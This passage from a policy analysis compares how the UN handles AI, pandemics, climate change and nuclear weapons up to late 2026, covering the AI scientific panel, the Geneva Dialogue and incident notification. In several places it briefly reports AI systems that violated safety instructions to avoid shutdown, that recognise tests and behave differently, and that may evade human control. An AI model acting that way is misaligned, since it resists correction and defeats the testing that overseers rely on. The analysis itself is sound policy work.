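The date of a third edition will affect how useful it can be. With the five-year interval that Guterres first proposed, it would appear in 2031. If the UN keeps the two-year interval between its surveys so far, it would run the next one in early 2028. Governments plan to review the Pact for the Future that year, and the results could reach diplomats in time, unlike those of the first edition.

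Whoever is in charge will also have to decide whether to fix the AI entry. Separating AI from frontier technologies, and misuse from loss of control, would show what respondents fear, but the results would no longer be comparable with those from 2024 and 2026. The UN could avoid this by running both versions once, asking half the respondents about the old entry and half about the new ones, and measuring the difference. With about 1,300 respondents, each half would have roughly 650, enough to compare the averages but with a wider margin of error than before.

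## AI, pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons in the UN system at the end of 2026

A government that finds a new strain of influenza in a patient must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the evidence, but no international rule requires a company to tell anyone if it finds its AI system evading human control. A rule like WHO's does more to prepare governments for a crisis than a high ranking in a survey of risks, and the number of such rules differs widely among AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons.

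The table compares four things governments can rely on: scientists who assess the danger for them, a binding treaty, a duty to notify others when something goes wrong, and an institution with the staff and authority to act.

| | AI | Pandemics | Climate change | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific body** | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI; first report July 2026 | No standing panel; WHO convenes expert committees | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), since 1988 | Panel on the effects of nuclear war; report due in 2027 |
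| **Binding treaty** | None in the UN system | International Health Regulations, amended in 2024; the Pandemic Agreement of 2025 needs an annex and 60 ratifications | Climate convention (1992) and Paris Agreement (2015) | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 |
| **Duty to notify** | None worldwide; some national and European rules | Within 24 hours | Regular reports on emissions; nothing for sudden events | Reactor accidents that could affect other countries; not accidents with weapons |
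| **Institution that acts** | None; the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is for discussion | WHO declares emergencies and sends experts | Annual conferences and climate funds, without power to enforce | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects; the Security Council can impose obligations |

### Pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, require governments to report certain events to WHO within 24 hours. These always include cases of a few diseases, such as smallpox, along with other events that are serious or unusual and might spread abroad. The head of WHO can then declare an international emergency based on the risk, before harm is widespread. He did so for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, when the outbreak would not yet have met the Emergency Platform's test.

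Many governments did little after that declaration, and in June 2024 they agreed to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments came into force in September 2025. The United States had rejected them that July, and it left WHO in January 2026.

Governments adopted a second treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. They left the hardest question, how countries will share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they will get in return, to an annex. Under the main text, participating drug companies would set aside 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests for WHO to distribute, and donate at least half of that. Many developing countries wanted firm guarantees before handing over samples, while governments with large drug industries worried that the terms might put companies off.

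Negotiators were to submit the Pandemic Agreement's annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2026, and no government can sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex. WHO's tobacco convention took 21 months to come into force, and it required only 40 ratifications. Even if the annex had been finished on time, the Pandemic Agreement would therefore probably not have been binding by the end of 2026.

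Of the four risks, climate change has the strongest scientific assessment. The IPCC assesses published research rather than doing its own, and governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. Its first assessment came out in 1990, and governments adopted the climate convention in 1992. Under the Paris Agreement, each party must submit a national plan every five years and report regularly on its emissions, but it chooses its own targets, and the committee that checks compliance cannot impose penalties.

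The climate treaties have nothing like the 24-hour rule, since climate change is a slow process. They still have legal effects that a resolution would not. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate, relying partly on these treaties. States can also leave them. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and announced that month that it would also withdraw from the climate convention and the IPCC.

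The law on nuclear weapons is strictest about their spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states. The other parties promise never to acquire such weapons and accept inspections by the IAEA, which can report a violation to the Security Council. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The five recognised states promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

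Governments review the Non-Proliferation Treaty roughly every five years. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document, and governments scheduled the next for 27 April to 22 May 2026 in New York. A review conference can damage or restore confidence in the treaty, but it does not decide whether the treaty continues, because the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed in 1986 to notify one another of reactor accidents that could spread radiation across borders. They left each state to decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, where the danger is greatest.

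The UN had also neglected the science of nuclear war since a study in 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked Guterres to appoint 21 scientists to study the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war, with a report due in 2027. France, Russia and the United Kingdom, all nuclear-armed, voted against the study.

### What governments promised on AI

In the non-binding Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on its governance within the UN, and to help developing countries acquire the skills and computing power to use AI. They also promised to promote compatible national rules, transparency and human oversight. The commitments cover only civilian uses.

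In the same month, another organisation, the Council of Europe, opened the first treaty devoted to AI for signature, a convention on AI, human rights and democracy. Countries outside Europe can join, but the convention is mainly about protecting rights and was not designed for emergencies.

Some duties to report incidents exist below the global level. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted that providers of high-risk systems on the European Union's market will have to report serious incidents. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing and meeting summary, that California's law SB 53 also has reporting rules, which cover four categories of risk. They also described a US executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give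 the federal government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release.

A developer could comply with all these rules without informing most of the world's governments. In the payment failure imagined earlier, where forty countries depend on one system, the regulator in the developer's home country might learn of the fault first and would have no international duty to tell the others. WHO would learn of a similar disease outbreak the next day.

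### The scientific panel and catastrophic risk

In August 2025, the General Assembly settled the details of the panel and the dialogue in resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They serve for three years, independently of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

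Like the IPCC, the panel is meant to inform policy without prescribing it, but governments do not approve its text. The members had full discretion over the report and stated that it does not represent the UN's views. This let them publish quickly, on 1 July 2026, less than a year after the resolution. It also means that no government has endorsed the findings in the way that governments endorse the IPCC's summaries.

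The panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It described two main ways this could happen. Private individuals with little expertise could use AI to cause harm, including through fraud, financial manipulation, cyberattacks and biotechnology. Developers could lose control of highly autonomous systems, because nobody has a reliable way to control them. In laboratory tests, some systems had already violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

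The panel's wording is much more direct than "associated risks" in the Declaration on Future Generations, but it uses "catastrophic" loosely. Researchers on global risk do not count fraud as a catastrophe, however common it is, and the panel gave no scale or probability, so a reader could take the sentence to mean either a wave of financial crime or the death of millions.

The panel's inclusion of loss of control still carries some weight. Ressa said the panel had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, as The National reported in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The forty members who accepted the text have very different specialities, and many are more interested in languages, health or children's rights than in loss of control.

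When Bengio presented the report, he said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The panel claimed only that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will not violate their instructions. This claim is narrower because an agent can violate its instructions without harming anyone.

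The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the danger, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". It explained that better evidence is hard to get because companies design most safety tests, government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share, and some systems can recognise a test and might behave differently in it.

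Among the older bodies, the IPCC can use temperature records that anyone can check, and the IAEA can send inspectors into nuclear plants. The AI panel depends on published research and on what companies disclose.

The AI panel's limit to civilian uses creates a second gap. The panel cannot examine an AI system that interprets missile warnings for a nuclear-armed state, although a mistake there could be one of the quickest ways for an AI failure to kill millions. The 21 scientists on the nuclear panel are unlikely to fill the gap because they study what a nuclear war would do. The AI panel also considers biological weapons made with AI outside its mandate to the extent that they concern the military domain. It can study what a terrorist group might do with an AI system, but not what a state's weapons laboratory might do with the same one.

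The panel made no formal policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its work. But it came close to making some. It wrote that better preparation with the operators of critical infrastructure was needed, as were rules on liability and incident reporting that take AI agents into account. It also described a UN platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Emergency planners could use these ideas, but the panel did not connect them with the UN's own plans for global shocks.

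### The Geneva Dialogue

Governments discussed the report a few days later at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers.

The UN's own news service had advertised the meeting partly as one about catastrophe. The question at its heart, wrote Kawamori (2026), in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, was whether AI could benefit everyone without causing such harm. The outcome had a different emphasis. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of growing agreement, as reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

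- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights need protection throughout the development and use of AI, and children need it especially.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

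None of the four deals with catastrophic risk, loss of control or emergencies. Participants may still have raised these subjects, because the co-chairs were looking for agreement and had to leave out points on which participants disagreed. Safety was one of the meeting's four themes, and Tanner and colleagues reported that some experts thought the panel's report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others in the same conversation found the Dialogue abstract.

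When the panel's report came out, Guterres had urged governments not to delay, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). In Geneva he asked for controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on child safety, secure access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He did not propose reviving anything like the Emergency Platform.

The panel's members have three-year terms, but the Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel is due to deliver a fuller report in time for that meeting. After it, governments would have to decide whether to continue the Dialogue, and the review of the Compact that begins later in 2027 would be a natural time to do so.

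### How AI became a digital subject

The UN had a place for AI under digital policy before it had any general programme on extreme risks. Guterres appointed a panel on digital cooperation in 2018 and published a plan based on its work in June 2020, three months before the anniversary declaration that led to his report *Our Common Agenda*. When he wrote the report, his staff already had experts and a list of unfinished tasks on digital cooperation, and AI regulation fitted easily into that work.

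In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI, supported by the office of his technology envoy. The body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and governments wrote both into the Global Digital Compact. The panel later cited the Compact and the advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, for its premise that the UN is the foremost forum on global catastrophic risks.

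The organisation of the Summit of the Future reinforced the separation. Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact, while Germany and Namibia led those on the Pact, including the paragraphs on global shocks. A diplomat who wanted the emergency provisions to name AI would have had to raise it in the Pact talks, whose leaders could reasonably reply that colleagues were already dealing with it. Much the same happened to nuclear weapons in the Declaration on Future Generations.

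AI was most likely left out of the examples of global shocks through a series of convenient choices. The published drafts contain no sign that anyone proposed including it and was overruled.

### What governments said they wanted

Governments disagreed about how large a part the UN should play. The United States moved from reluctance to open opposition. In 2024 it sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, about safe systems for sustainable development, and it was content with the Compact as long as no new UN office followed. In September 2025 President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate,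 though two of the members are American.

The United States still sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva. She emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. Her government prefers voluntary arrangements with its own companies and agreements with friendly states. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

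China wants the UN to lead because, it said in October 2024, a few countries should not monopolise the rules. Its 2024 resolution was about helping developing countries build AI capacity. China has also been building an organisation outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials present the organisation as a way to help countries develop their own abilities and narrow the "intelligence gap". Experts at the Brookings discussion were unimpressed, and noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed.

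At a summit in Havana in September 2023, leaders of the Group of 77, which has 134 developing countries as members, rejected technological monopolies and asked for technology and finance on fairer terms. The same priority appeared in the more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultations before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Members of the Group of 77 make up over two thirds of UN member states, so they probably account for much of that result.

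Their priority is reasonable, because a health ministry that cannot afford computing power has little immediate use for a protocol on systems that escape control. But capacity and safety overlap more than the ranking suggests. A country without specialists who can test an AI system also cannot tell whether that system caused a failure in its hospitals or banks, and would depend on the developer to explain it. In Geneva the European Union stressed a third concern, the need for an independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom.

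These arguments are about who should write the rules and who should benefit. They are not reasons to leave AI out of planning for global shocks, although the US government would probably object to a strong UN role in that planning too.

### Faster attention, or a separate box?

AI's separate route looks like a success to those who compare it with the UN's handling of other dangers. The Assembly promised a scientific panel in September 2024 and received its first report 21 months later. The UN waited 36 years before asking for a new study of nuclear war. Geoengineering is a closer comparison because it is also new and technological. In early 2024 Switzerland proposed a group of experts on methods of reflecting sunlight back into space, but withdrew the proposal when governments at the UN's environment assembly could not agree. AI was the only one of the 28 risks in the UN's survey to get both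 a new scientific body and a new forum for all governments in those years.

The speed is less remarkable when compared with the IPCC, which also took about two years to produce its first report. Governments adopted a climate treaty only two years later, but no comparable treaty on AI is in sight.

On the less favourable reading, governments confined AI to bodies that assess and discuss it, while emergency planning went on elsewhere. The panel cannot receive a notification or convene anyone. The Dialogue meets for two days and has no staff to respond to a crisis. Action 54, the Pact's weak provision on global shocks, mentions neither body. If a dangerous system spread in the months between meetings, the Dialogue would have no task, and the panel could only issue one of the thematic briefs that the Assembly allows it. The planned subjects include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness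 of rules but not emergencies, though others can be added.

The separation was not complete. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript, shows that the UN's disaster-risk office helped to run the Dialogue's session on safe AI. The same office supported the first Global Risk Report, so some UN staff work on both subjects and could carry questions from one to the other. But helping to run a session is a slight connection, and it gives little evidence about whether anyone has included AI in an emergency procedure.

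Handling AI separately is also normal, since climate change and pandemics have their own institutions and Action 54 does not name them either. WHO's process works as emergency planning because one organization covers notification, assessment and response, whereas the AI process includes only assessment and discussion. Moving AI into the general work on shocks would not have added notification and response, because governments rejected the Emergency Platform. If supporters of UN work on AI had relied on the platform, they might have ended up with a one-word mention of AI in a paragraph and no scientific panel.

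The first reading is therefore the better account of what happened up to 2026. The second identifies what is missing but attributes too much of it to the separation. Most of the gap comes from governments' refusal to create a general emergency mechanism.

A duty to notify might be the easiest part to add, and would not need a treaty. Astronomers in the International Asteroid Warning Network, set up on the UN's recommendation, notify the UN when an object more than ten metres across has a more than one per cent chance of hitting the Earth within about 20 years. They first did so in January 2025, for an asteroid called 2024 YR4, though later observations showed it was not a danger. The system relies on a published threshold and a list of people to contact.

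AI developers could adopt something similar, with a test result in place of a probability of impact. Many observatories can check an asteroid's orbit, but the developer may be the only one able to run the test, and it has commercial reasons to withhold the result. The result might also be wrong if the AI system can detect that it is being tested. Governments would need independent testers before they could rely on such notices, and the panel found that institutions of that kind were still "embryonic".

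They would also need the United States and China. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in autumn 2026 unless those two countries cooperated on particular problems. Their examples, both emergency subjects, were the response to incidents with freely downloadable models and the reporting of AI risks in the financial system. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra.

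By November 2026 new co-chairs were preparing the second Dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They could put incident notification on the agenda without a new resolution, because safe and trustworthy AI is already one of the themes the Assembly set. But they would have to persuade governments that ranked capacity first to spend some of the two days on it.
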